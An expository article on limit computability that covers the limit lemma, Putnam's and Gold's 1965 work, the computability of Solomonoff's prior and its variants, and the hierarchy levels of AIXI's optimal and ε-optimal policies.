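# Limit computability and the placement of Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical inductors

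## What it means to compute something in the limit

In computability theory, a quantity is limit-computable if some program can produce an endless series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even if there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Every computable quantity is limit-computable, and so are many uncomputable ones. Logicians developed the notion between 1959 and 1965, and researchers later used it to assess idealised reasoners. Its relation to three of these is well studied: Solomonoff's prior, a rule for predicting a sequence of symbols from the programs that might have produced it; AIXI, an agent that chooses actions using a version of that prior; and logical inductors, procedures from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Whether and in what sense each is limit-computable bears on whether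 a real machine could even approximate it.

### Guessing at the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program p, whether p ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program gets this right for every p. Suppose some program H did. Then you could write a program q that runs H on q's own code, halts if H outputs "does not halt", and loops forever if H outputs "halts", so H would be wrong about q.

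A procedure can still guess whether p halts. It starts with the answer "does not halt" and runs p, changing the answer to "halts" if p stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually correct, either from the start if p never stops or from the moment p stops. But while p is running, the procedure can't tell whether "does not halt" is its final answer. After a billion steps, p may be one step from stopping or may run forever, and the answer is the same in both cases.

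A function f is limit-computable if there is a computable function φ(x,k) that converges to f(x) as k grows. Here x is the input, k is the stage, and φ must be computable in the ordinary sense, giving an answer in finite time for every x and k. If the values are whole numbers, converging means staying constant from some stage on, because different whole numbers are at least 1 apart. A set is limit-computable if the function that gives 1 for members and 0 for non-members is, which means that the yes/no guesses about any one input change only finitely often. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare φ to an anytime algorithm, which you can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if φ ran long enough, "which we do not know".

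A less artificial example is the problem of finding the shortest program that reproduces a given finite list of inputs and outputs. Schubert, in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (1974), showed that no program can solve this for all such lists, at least on a universal machine and with a computable measure of length, but that a limit procedure can. The first guess is a program with the list written into it. At stage k, the procedure runs all the shorter programs for k steps each and switches to the shortest one that has reproduced the list so far. There are only finitely many shorter programs, so the switching eventually stops, and the last guess is correct. But you can't rule out at any stage that a shorter program, still running, will also reproduce the list.

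### Counting quantifiers

Logicians measure how far such problems are from computable ones by counting quantifiers. The arithmetical hierarchy, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski introduced independently in the 1940s, sorts sets by how many alternating quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all") are needed to define them. The quantifiers range over numbers and come before a computable relation R. Only the lowest levels of the hierarchy matter here.

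| Level | x belongs to the set exactly when ... | Example: the programs that ... |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an a with R(x,a) | halt |
| Π1 | for all a, R(x,a) | never halt |
| Σ2 | there is an a such that for all b, R(x,a,b) | halt on only finitely many inputs |
| Π2 | for all a there is a b with R(x,a,b) | halt on every input |
| Δ2 | a Σ2 definition and a Π2 definition both hold | halt; also those that never halt |

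For "halts", a is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. For "halts on every input", a is an input and b is a number of steps that suffices for that input. Negating a definition swaps "there exists" and "for all", so the complement of a Σ2 set is Π2. A definition can include a quantifier that has no effect, so every Σ1 set and every Π1 set is also Δ2. Δ2 also contains sets that are neither Σ1 nor Π1.

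### The limit lemma

The limit-computable sets are exactly the Δ2 sets, and also exactly the sets that a program could compute with a halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. Joseph Shoenfield proved the oracle version in "On degrees of unsolvability" (*Annals of Mathematics*, 1959). Jockusch (2001) wrote in *In Memoriam* that it had been the fundamental tool for studying problems no harder than halting ever since. Terwijn (2002) states the Δ2 version, also under Shoenfield's name.

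The proof goes round in a circle, from guesses to quantifiers to an oracle and back to guesses.

Suppose φ(x,k) gives yes/no guesses about whether x is in a set A, and the guesses settle on the correct answer for every x. Then x is in A exactly when there is a stage s such that φ(x,t) is "yes" for all t ≥ s. This is a Σ2 definition. It is also true that x is in A exactly when for every stage s there is some t ≥ s at which φ(x,t) is "yes", because guesses that settle but keep returning to "yes" must settle on "yes". This is a Π2 definition. Since A has both kinds of definition, it is Δ2.

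A halting oracle is enough to decide any Δ2 set A. Both A and its complement have Σ2 definitions, so there are computable relations R and S such that x is in A exactly when some a makes R(x,a,b) true for all b, and x is outside A exactly when some a makes S(x,a,b) true for all b. For a given a, the oracle can determine whether R(x,a,b) is true for all b, because this holds exactly when a search through b = 0, 1, 2, ... for a counterexample never halts. The same is true of S. An algorithm can therefore query the oracle about both relations for a = 0, 1, 2, ... in turn. Since x is either in A or outside it, the oracle eventually reports a search that never halts. If that search was for a counterexample to R, x is in A, and if it was for a counterexample to S, x is outside A.

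Suppose a program computes A by calling a halting oracle. No such oracle exists, but we can compute A in the limit by imitating one. At stage k, we run the program for at most k steps. Whenever it asks whether some program q halts, we run q for k steps and answer "yes" if q has stopped by then and "no" otherwise. If the run finishes, its output is the guess; if not, the guess is "no". Early guesses may be wrong. But the run with a true oracle takes finitely many steps and asks about finitely many programs, so there is a stage by which all of those that halt have done so. Once k is at least that large and at least the length of the true run, every imitated answer is correct, the imitated run matches the true one, and the guess never changes again.

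Some problems are not limit computable, such as deciding whether a program halts on every input. The proof uses Turing's diagonal argument. Suppose φ(p,k) is a procedure whose guesses settle on the correct answer for every program p as k grows. Let q be a program that, on input n, checks φ(q,k) for k = n+1, n+2, and so on, and halts when it finds a "no". (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.) If the guesses about q settle on "yes", then for large n there is no later "no", so q runs forever on those inputs and "yes" is wrong. If they settle on "no", then q finds a "no" and halts on every input, so "no" is wrong.

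### Putnam and Gold in 1965

Hilary Putnam reached the same class by loosening the idea of a decision procedure. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked which sets become decidable if the procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times and nobody need be able to tell when it has finished. Someone who always accepts the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and then be right from then on, without ever being sure of it. In an earlier version, a New York University report from June 1961 titled *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, Putnam called this "Humean induction", after David Hume, who argued that no run of past observations can guarantee the next one. The journal article dropped the name.

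Putnam's Theorem 1 identifies these "trial and error predicates" with the sets that are both Σ2 and Π2. Putnam derived the guesses from the definitions without an oracle, using R and S as above. At stage y, the procedure checks each a against all b below y and finds the smallest a for which exactly one of the two relations has met a counterexample. It guesses "yes" if R has not met one and "no" if S has not. False candidates are eventually eliminated, and the guess stops changing once the procedure settles on the smallest a for which one relation has no counterexample at all.

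Theorem 2 adds the requirement that the guesses change at most k times, with the same k for all inputs. The halting problem meets it with k = 1. Putnam proved that the sets which meet it for some k are exactly the Boolean combinations of Σ1 sets, which are built from finitely many Σ1 sets with "and", "or" and "not". To see why, suppose the guesses change at most k times, and count the opening guess as change zero. "At least i changes occur" and "the i-th change is to 'yes'" are both Σ1 conditions, because if they are true, you can confirm them by waiting. An input is in the set exactly when, for some i up to k, the i-th change is to "yes" and no further change follows, which is a finite Boolean combination of these conditions. For the converse, any Boolean combination of Σ1 sets can be written as a union of n differences, each consisting of the members of a Σ1 set A that are not in a Σ1 set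 B. The procedure guesses "yes" whenever the input has turned up in some A but not yet in the matching B, and "no" otherwise. Each A can switch the guess to "yes" at most once and each B can switch it to "no" at most once, so there are at most 2n changes.

Many limit-computable sets fail this test. One example is the set of finite lists of programs in which an even number of the programs halt. If you guess from the number that have halted so far, your guess changes at most n times on a list of n programs, so it eventually settles. But no fixed k bounds the number of changes for all lists. Suppose a guessing procedure changes its guess at most k times on any list. Then one can write k+1 programs that run the procedure on their own list and halt one at a time, each as soon as the current guess is right. Each halt makes the guess wrong, so the procedure needs k+1 changes to end up correct, one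 more than it is allowed.

Putnam's paper and E. Mark Gold's *Limiting recursion* both appeared in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold (1965) called a class of problems solved in the limit if an algorithm generates, for each problem, an infinite sequence of guesses that from some point on are all correct and all the same. The guesses must eventually be the same because Gold allowed problems with several correct answers, and a procedure could otherwise keep switching between them forever. Gold also considered guessing whole objects from growing data, which became a theory of learning. Schubert credits the Δ2 characterisation to both Gold and Putnam.

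Schubert went on to iterate the limit, as did Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) in *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy*. For example, two nested limits decide whether a program halts on every input. The inner limit decides whether it halts on all inputs up to n, since you can guess "no" until it has halted on all of them and "yes" from then on. The outer limit follows these settled answers as n grows. They can change at most once, from "yes" to "no", so they converge to the right answer. Criscuolo and colleagues proved that k nested limits decide exactly the sets in Δₖ₊₁. They also pointed out that with one limit you can act on the latest guess and be wrong only finitely often, whereas with two there is no effective way to extract a single running guess that ends up correct.

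### Knowing when to stop

Even with a single limit, there may be no way to compute how long to wait for the right answer. A modulus of convergence for φ is a function m such that φ(x,k) equals f(x) for every k from m(x) on. Such a function exists whenever the guesses settle, but if it were computable, f would be too, because a program could compute m(x) and then output φ(x,m(x)). So if f is limit-computable but not computable, no guessing procedure for it has a computable modulus. For the halting problem, m(p) has to be at least the number of steps that p takes to stop, if it stops, and any computable upper bound on that number, however large, would solve the halting problem. The limiting probabilities of logical inductors raise the same difficulty.

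A halting oracle makes it possible to compute the modulus. The lecture notes *The Limit Lemma* (2022) contain a short argument for this. The pairs (x,s) for which the guess about x changes after stage s form a Σ1 set, because you can confirm that a pair belongs by running φ until the change occurs. The oracle can therefore decide membership, and by checking s = 0, 1, 2, ... in turn you find the earliest stage after which the guess about x never changes, which is the modulus at x.

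Putnam used the modulus to solve the problem in the title of the 1965 paper. Mostowski had looked for a consistent formula of first-order logic without identity that has no model among the Boolean combinations of Σ1 sets. (A model here interprets the formula's predicate letters as relations between natural numbers that make the formula true.) Putnam proved that no such formula exists. Logicians already knew that every consistent formula has a model in Δ2, and Putnam took one and renamed its elements. The new name of a number i encodes i together with the first stage b after which the guesses about all numbers up to i no longer change. Anyone who has the name can read off b and look up the final answer at once. The name may not be genuine, but if its b is too early, a later change in the guesses will show this. For a relation between n numbers, the answer therefore changes at most n times,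 so by Theorem 2 the new model is among the Boolean combinations of Σ1 sets.

### When the guesses approach a real number

When f(x) is a real number, such as a probability or an expected reward, the guesses φ(x,k) are fractions that need only converge to f(x). For every margin, however small, all the guesses from some stage on lie within that margin of f(x), though they may never equal it. Comparing f(x) with a threshold is therefore harder than approximating it.

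The guesses 1/2 + (−1)^k/k for k = 1, 2, 3, ... run −1/2, 1, 1/6, 3/4, 3/10, 2/3, ... and converge to 1/2. If you use the current guess to decide whether the limit is greater than 1/2, your answer switches between "no" and "yes" at every stage forever. If the guesses varied in the same way around 0.5001, the switching would stop after about ten thousand stages. The answer can keep switching forever only when the limit exactly equals the number it is compared with. This matters for an agent that has to pick the better of two actions, because the two can easily be equally good.

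In this example the answer is obviously "no", and a procedure that recognised the formula would get it right, but no procedure gets it right in general. For a program p, let f(p) be 1/2 + 2^(−n), where n is the smallest input on which p fails to halt. If p halts on every input, let f(p) be 1/2. This f is limit-computable. At stage k, guess 1/2 + 2^(−m), where m is the smallest input on which p has not halted within k steps, or k if that is smaller. As k grows, m never decreases, and the guesses converge to f(p). Since f(p) is greater than 1/2 exactly when p fails to halt on some input, a procedure whose guesses about whether f(p) > 1/2 always converged to the right answer would also determine in the limit whether p halts on every input. That problem is not limit-computable.

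For this reason, it matters how one extends the hierarchy from sets to real-valued functions. Leike and Hutter classify f by the set of all pairs (x,q), with q rational, for which f(x) > q, and they call f limit-computable if that set is Δ2. Any such f has guesses that converge to it. The stage-k guess for f(x) comes from halving an interval k times, using the stage-k guesses about which half contains f(x). Each choice of half eventually becomes correct and stays correct, so the guesses converge. The function built from programs above shows that the converse fails, so their definition is stricter than requiring convergent guesses, but only because of cases where f(x) equals q. A proof that a function is limit-computable in their sense therefore also yields convergent guesses, but a proof that it falls outside their class does not by itself rule them out.

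## Learning in the limit and Solomonoff's prior

The limit procedures described so far run for longer and longer on a fixed input, whereas a learner also receives more and more data. Suppose a learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2), ... of an unknown computable function f one at a time and guesses a program for f after each value. By Gold's criterion, the learner identifies f in the limit if its guesses eventually settle permanently on one program that computes f.

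### Naming the first program that fits

A simple learner works from a computable list of programs p₀, p₁, p₂, ..., each of which halts on every input. After each new value, the learner runs the programs in order on the inputs seen so far and names the first one that reproduces all the data. Suppose some program on the list computes f, and let p_j be the first that does. Each earlier program disagrees with f on some input. Once the data include such an input for every earlier program, the learner names p_j and never changes its guess. Guesses only move down the list, so the learner changes its guess at most j times.

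This works, for example, for the functions that are 0 from some input on, because you can list them by listing the finite sequences of values that precede the zeros. If the data are 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., the learner eventually outputs a program for "3, 1, then zeros", though it can't rule out a 7 at the millionth input.

No such list contains every computable function defined on all inputs. If one did, the function g(x) = p_x(x) + 1 would be computable, since every p_x halts, and so would be on the list. But g differs from each p_x at input x.

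A different kind of learner might still succeed without a list. In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) discuss "self-describing" functions, whose first value f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. They prove that no computable list of total functions contains every self-describing function. Yet a learner can identify each one by reading f(0) and naming that program.

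No computable learner identifies every computable function. Suppose one did, and let s be any finite sequence of data. Continuing s with 0s forever and continuing it with 1s forever give two different computable functions, so the learner must settle on different programs for them, and at least one of these programs differs from its guess after s. Trying longer and longer runs of 0s and, separately, of 1s will therefore find a run that changes the guess. Adding that run to s and repeating the process produces a computable function on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so the learner does not identify that function, contradicting the assumption.

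With a halting oracle, the simple learner would succeed on every computable function. It could go through the list of all programs and skip any that fails to halt on an input seen so far.

Learning is harder still when the data are only positive examples, such as sentences of an unknown language, with no information about which strings are not sentences. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts Gold's 1967 result that a learner can identify any collection of finite languages from such data, but not a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) required only that the learner eventually produce new, valid strings, and proved that some learner can do this for every countable list of languages. According to *Representative Language Generation* (2025), generation becomes as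 hard as identification under the strongest form of the requirement that the output also cover the breadth of the language.

### Weighing all programs at once

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence using every program that reproduces the data so far, rather than settling on one. Shorter programs get more weight in the prediction.

The definition uses a universal machine that reads its input one bit at a time and writes output bits that it never erases. If you feed it coin flips, Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

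M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum includes a program only if the machine needs all of it to produce x, since otherwise it would also include every longer program that begins with it. A given 10-bit program has probability 1/1024 and a given 20-bit program about one in a million, so M(x) is high when x has a short program.

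You can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p has written x. The total never decreases, because the machine does not erase its output, and it converges to M(x). This makes M lower semicomputable, meaning that each of its values is the limit of a computable, never-decreasing sequence. But the total gives no upper bound on M(x), since a short program that is still running may later write x.

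Some programs write x and then nothing more. They count towards M(x) but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). M is therefore a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution over growing strings except that some probability may be lost at each step.

The predicted probability that 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), which is called conditional M. Suppose the data come from a program p that writes an infinite sequence. Then M(x) is at least 2^(−|p|) for every initial part x of the sequence, however long. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that conditional M assigned to the successive bits of x. A product of infinitely many probabilities can stay above a fixed positive number only if they approach 1, so the probability that conditional M assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1.

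Solomonoff extended this to random sources with computable probabilities. Solomonoff (2009) states in *Algorithmic Probability* that the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most about 0.35k, where k is the number of bits the machine needs to describe the source. For a 100-bit source, this bound is about 35, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence runs.

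### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required that, whenever the data follow a computable pattern, an adequate method eventually give the next observation a probability above one half and keep doing so. He also required the method to be computable, or at least computable enough that one could work out how many confirming cases it needs.

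No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, making the next bit 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half.

Laplace's rule, for example, puts the probability of a 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. Continuing like this gives 101010..., an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns.

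Carnap replied that some computable patterns don't matter. One of Putnam's examples was a series in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. But the sequence 101010... follows a law of that kind, since each bit depends only on the one before it.

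Putnam believed that another method could meet both requirements. It predicts with the first hypothesis, among those scientists have proposed, that fits the data, so it is the simple learner with scientists supplying the list. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, objects that the comparison is unfair. The method is computable, but any list that includes every computable pattern is uncomputable. A Bayesian predictor, which weighs the hypotheses on a list by prior probabilities, would do just as well if it could use the same list.

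The diagonal argument also proves that M is not computable (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). If M were computable, you could compute a sequence in which M gives each bit a conditional probability of at most one half, given the bits before it. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But some program p would output this sequence, so M would also give those bits a probability of at least 2^(−|p|), which is impossible once t is greater than |p|.

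Putnam's argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor M, because M is not computable. Some sequences still go against M's predictions at every step, but none of them is computable, and M is guaranteed to succeed only on data from computable sources.

### Why predictions are harder than M itself

The running total for M(x) only goes up, but a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.125 to M(x1) and 0.125 to M(x0), and take M(x) to be their sum. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. If you then find programs that add 0.25 to M(x0), the estimate falls to 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. Programs that add another 0.125 to M(x1) bring it up to 0.25/0.625 = 0.4. You can never tell from the current estimate which way it will move next.

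The estimates still converge, because both totals do and M(x) is never zero. Leike and Hutter therefore place conditional M in Δ2. (Their formulas overlook the case where the ratio exactly equals the threshold q, but the estimates converge even then.)

Conditional M is not Σ1, which means that no computable procedure can approximate all its predictions from below. Sterkenburg proves this with a variant of Putnam's argument. If there were such a procedure, we could feed the predictor 0s until the procedure's lower bound on the probability of another 0 exceeded one half. This must happen eventually, because the predictor succeeds on all computable sequences, and an endless run of 0s is computable. We could then make the next bit 1, return to 0s until the bound exceeded one half again, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives more than one half to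 the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its success on computable sequences.

Conditional M is not Π1 either. Its predictions before any data arrive are the values of M. If you could approximate these from above as well as from below, you could bound the remaining error, and M would be computable, which it is not.

### Repairing the lost probability

Solomonoff's normalisation is one of two common ways to turn M into a true probability distribution. It shares out the lost probability at each step, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1 while their ratio stays at M(x0)/M(x1). In the worked example, leaving out the programs that stop after x had this effect. The normalised prior is never smaller than M, so it keeps M's guarantee of success.

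Normalised M is also in Δ2, since it is obtained from convergent quantities by multiplication and division. It can't be Σ1 or Π1. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so approximating all but one of them from below would approximate the remaining one from above, and vice versa. Approximation from either side would therefore make the normalised prior computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

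The other repair is the measure mixture, which drops every program whose output is finite. To calculate it for a string x, you add up M over all n-bit extensions of x and take the limit as n grows. A program that stops writing drops out of the sum once the extensions are longer than its output. The result must still be multiplied by a constant to make the total probability 1.

This is harder to compute, though it looks tidier. A program has infinite output if, for every n, there is a step by which it has written n bits. This "for all, there exists" condition is why Leike and Hutter place the measure mixture in Π2. Calculating the mixture numerically takes two nested limits, because you let the sum converge for each n and then let n grow.

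The proof that one limit is not enough uses a specially built universal machine. For each n, let pₙ be a program that writes n+1 ones followed by a zero, then runs program number n on inputs 0, 1, 2, ... in turn and writes another 0 each time it halts. The output of pₙ is infinite exactly when program n halts on every input. The machine runs pₙ when given a certain code of n+2 bits. All its other programs come in pairs of equal length, and each program in a pair writes the other's output with every bit flipped.

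The paired programs contribute equally to the string of n+1 ones followed by a zero and to its mirror image, n+1 zeros followed by a one, so the measure mixture gives the two strings different values only if pₙ counts. The difference is 2^(−n−2) if program n halts on every input and zero otherwise. If guesses at the measure mixture converged, you could check whether the guessed difference was above 2^(−n−3), halfway between the two possibilities, and your answer would eventually settle. That would decide in the limit which programs halt on every input, which is impossible. Because there is a gap between the two possible differences, this proof rules out convergent guesses, not just convergent comparisons with a threshold.

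| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not computable | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| Normalised M | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| Measure mixture | Π2, not Δ2* | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2* |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2* | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2* |

Δ3 is the next level up from Δ2 and contains what a program could compute with an oracle for Σ2 questions. An asterisk marks rows whose "not" and "neither" claims are proved only for particular universal machines, such as the one just described. The results for M and normalised M hold for every universal machine.

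Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal model should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary machine could approximate it. M and its normalised form are limit-computable. The measure mixture is not, at least on some machines, even though it differs from M only in leaving out programs that eventually stop producing output.

### A defence or a defeat?

Solomonoff considered incomputability an advantage. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he calls an induction method complete if it finds any describable regularity in the data, and writes that "incomputability is the only way we can achieve completeness". In 1965, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had made a similar point about Putnam's argument. If every method that learns all computable patterns must be uncomputable, then uncomputability is not a defect specific to M.

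Solomonoff thought approximations were enough for practical work. A forecaster needs ways to search for good models, compare them, and estimate their future errors. The forecaster can estimate these errors by testing models on data held back from the search. None of this requires knowing how far the approximation is from M. Solomonoff compared this to finding a short route through many cities, where you can tell which of two routes is shorter without knowing the shortest possible one.

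The comparison works for M(x), where finding more programs always brings the estimate closer to the true value, but not for predictions, where finding more programs can move the estimate further away. In the worked example, suppose the search finds nothing more after the estimate reaches 0.4, so that 0.4 is correct. Then the first estimate, 0.5, was closer than the second, 0.25, even though the second used more programs.

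Sterkenburg thinks the escape from Putnam's argument fails, but first develops the best case for it. Suppose we count every lower semicomputable semimeasure as a possible learning method. M belongs to this class and is universal in it, which means that for each member there is a constant c > 0 such that M gives every string at least c times the probability that the member gives it. If we score predictors by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, M's total score on any sequence is worse than the member's by at most a constant. M would then be a possible method that does about as well as any other on any data.

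But a learning method consists of predictions, and M's predictions are only limit-computable, not lower semicomputable. If limit computability is enough for M to count as a method, then all limit-computable predictors should count, and M is not universal among those. With a halting oracle, you can carry out Putnam's construction against any limit-computable predictor. This gives a limit-computable sequence that that predictor never learns but another limit-computable predictor gets right. The same happens at every higher level of the hierarchy. Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands".

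Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we drop the claim that M matches every possible method and value it only for learning all computable sources, a weighted average of all computable probability distributions would also learn them. This average is not computable either, but it is simpler than M and, unlike M, loses no probability as sequences get longer.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the advice to approximate M is very informative. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal machine and limit on running time. The advice therefore rules out no computable method until someone specifies which universal machine to use and which approximations are better in the short run, and M's guarantee of success doesn't determine either choice.

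The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what happens to the guarantee when someone has to stop computing. Solomonoff is right that, for fixed data, a long enough search gives a prediction as close to M's as you like. But someone predicting a sequence has to announce each prediction before the next bit arrives. If a program decides how long to search each time, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, such as 101010... for Laplace's rule.

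## AIXI and its limit-computable versions

AIXI extends Solomonoff's approach from predicting a sequence to choosing actions. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. At each step, the agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given everything that has happened so far.

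AIXI considers every environment ν whose probabilities can be approximated from below, as M can. Each gets a positive weight w_ν, which is larger if the environment has a shorter program. AIXI's forecasts come from the mixture

ξ = the sum of w_ν · ν over all these environments.

AIXI multiplies the reward at step t by a discount γ_t, where the discounts have a finite sum. It takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. The value of a policy (a rule for acting) is its expected discounted reward divided by the sum of the remaining discounts, so it lies between 0 and 1.

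*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) calls AIXI's uncomputability its major drawback. Leike and Hutter asked how uncomputable it is. As with Solomonoff's prior, they require an ideal agent to be at least limit-computable. Otherwise, they write, the model would be "useless to guide practical research".

### Why no AIXI is computable

Suppose AIXI's policy were computable. Then you could program an environment that runs this policy alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first time the agent does something else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight in the mixture, say one in a million.

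In this environment, AIXI never departs from its policy and so receives 0 forever. It learns to predict the rewards from its own actions, so the value it expects falls towards 0 and eventually below one in a million. But the environment gave probability 1 to every percept so far, so its weight is still at least the original one in a million. By AIXI's calculation, a different action is therefore worth at least one in a million, which is more than it expects from its policy. Because AIXI maximises expected reward, it would depart, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

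This is the diagonal argument again, with rewards in place of predictions. It works for every universal machine.

### Ties between actions

AIXI chooses an action by comparing the values of its possible actions. If two actions are exactly equally good, a procedure whose guesses at their values converge may still switch between them forever, just as guesses whose limit is exactly a threshold may keep crossing it.

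*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses ties between actions to build an environment in which an exactly optimal policy is not limit-computable. The environment first draws a hidden number i, where every i has positive probability, and later shows the agent a signal that encodes a program. If the agent then takes action B, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it takes action A, it receives the same reward if the program halts on input i, and nothing otherwise. The two actions are equally good exactly when the program halts on every input. An agent that breaks ties in favour of A takes A in exactly those cases, so computing its policy would determine whether a program halts on every input, which no limit procedure can do.

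The difficulty in this example comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule. B is never worse than A, so an agent that always took B after the signal would lose nothing.

Accepting a small loss removes the problem in general. Suppose an agent has to choose once between actions A and B and accepts a loss of up to 0.1. It starts with either action and switches only when the other's estimated value is higher by more than 0.05. Eventually both estimates stay within 0.01 of the true values, so the estimated difference is off by at most 0.02. From then on, the agent switches only to an action that really is better by more than 0.03, so it switches at most once more. The final choice is worse than the alternative by at most 0.07, because a larger gap would have caused a switch.

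An ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of the best possible in every situation. The agent can keep its total loss over many choices within ε by accepting a loss of ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, and so on. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so they don't consider the restriction to ε-optimal policies severe.

### Rewards in a world that might end

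The second obstacle comes from Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite future. Some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, just as some programs behind M stop writing output. One can interpret this as the environment ending.

Hutter's definition, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, adds up the rewards in each possible future of m steps and weights each sum by the probability of that future. It then lets m grow without limit. As a result, a reward counts only in futures that never end.

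Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action B gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. We can ignore the discount on the first reward because it is the same for both actions. For m = 1, A has value 1 and B has value 0.01. For every larger m, A has value 0 because no future that starts with A lasts long enough to count, while B still has value 0.01. The agent therefore takes B and gets a reward of 0.01 instead of 1.

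The recursive definition instead adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever follows, which is 0 if the environment ends. Each reward is then weighted by the probability of receiving it, whatever happens afterwards. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.01, so the agent takes A.

This definition also makes the value easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so the recursive total over m steps can only rise as m grows. For each m, running more programs for longer can only raise the estimate. Increasing m and the running time together therefore approximates the total from below. To get the value, you divide by the probability of the history so far and by the remaining discounts, which you can also approximate from below. The ratio converges, as M's predictions do, so the recursive value is in Δ2.

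The iterative total can fall at any m, as it did from 1 to 0 in the example, so computing its limit takes two nested limits, one for the running time and one for m. The measure mixture is hard to compute for the same reason, since it also counts only programs whose output never ends.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether lost probability must mean that the environment ends, since it might only mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions. They treat the lost probability as total ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the recursive value again, but otherwise the two interpretations can favour different actions.

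In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the environment before the reward arrives. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe has a value of 1. Always taking the risk has a value of 2/3 if rewards stop when the environment ends, but 4/3 if every lost step still counts as the minimum reward of 1.

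Wyeth and Hutter also give conditions under which their value can be approximated from below, which is stronger than having convergent guesses. They note that this does not directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only convergent guesses.

### Upper and lower bounds

Exact optimality costs one level of the hierarchy because of ties, and the iterative value costs another. For agents with an infinite future, Leike and Hutter obtain these bounds:

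| Version of AIXI | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Δ4, Π2-hard* | Δ3, Π2-hard* |
| Recursive | Δ3, Σ1-hard* | Δ2, Σ1-hard* |

Δ4 is the level above Δ3. A policy is Π2-hard if a program with access to it could decide every Π2 set, and Σ1-hard if such a program could decide every Σ1 set. An asterisk marks results proved only for particular universal machines and, for the ε-optimal policies, only for a particular ε. The upper bounds hold for every choice of machine and ε.

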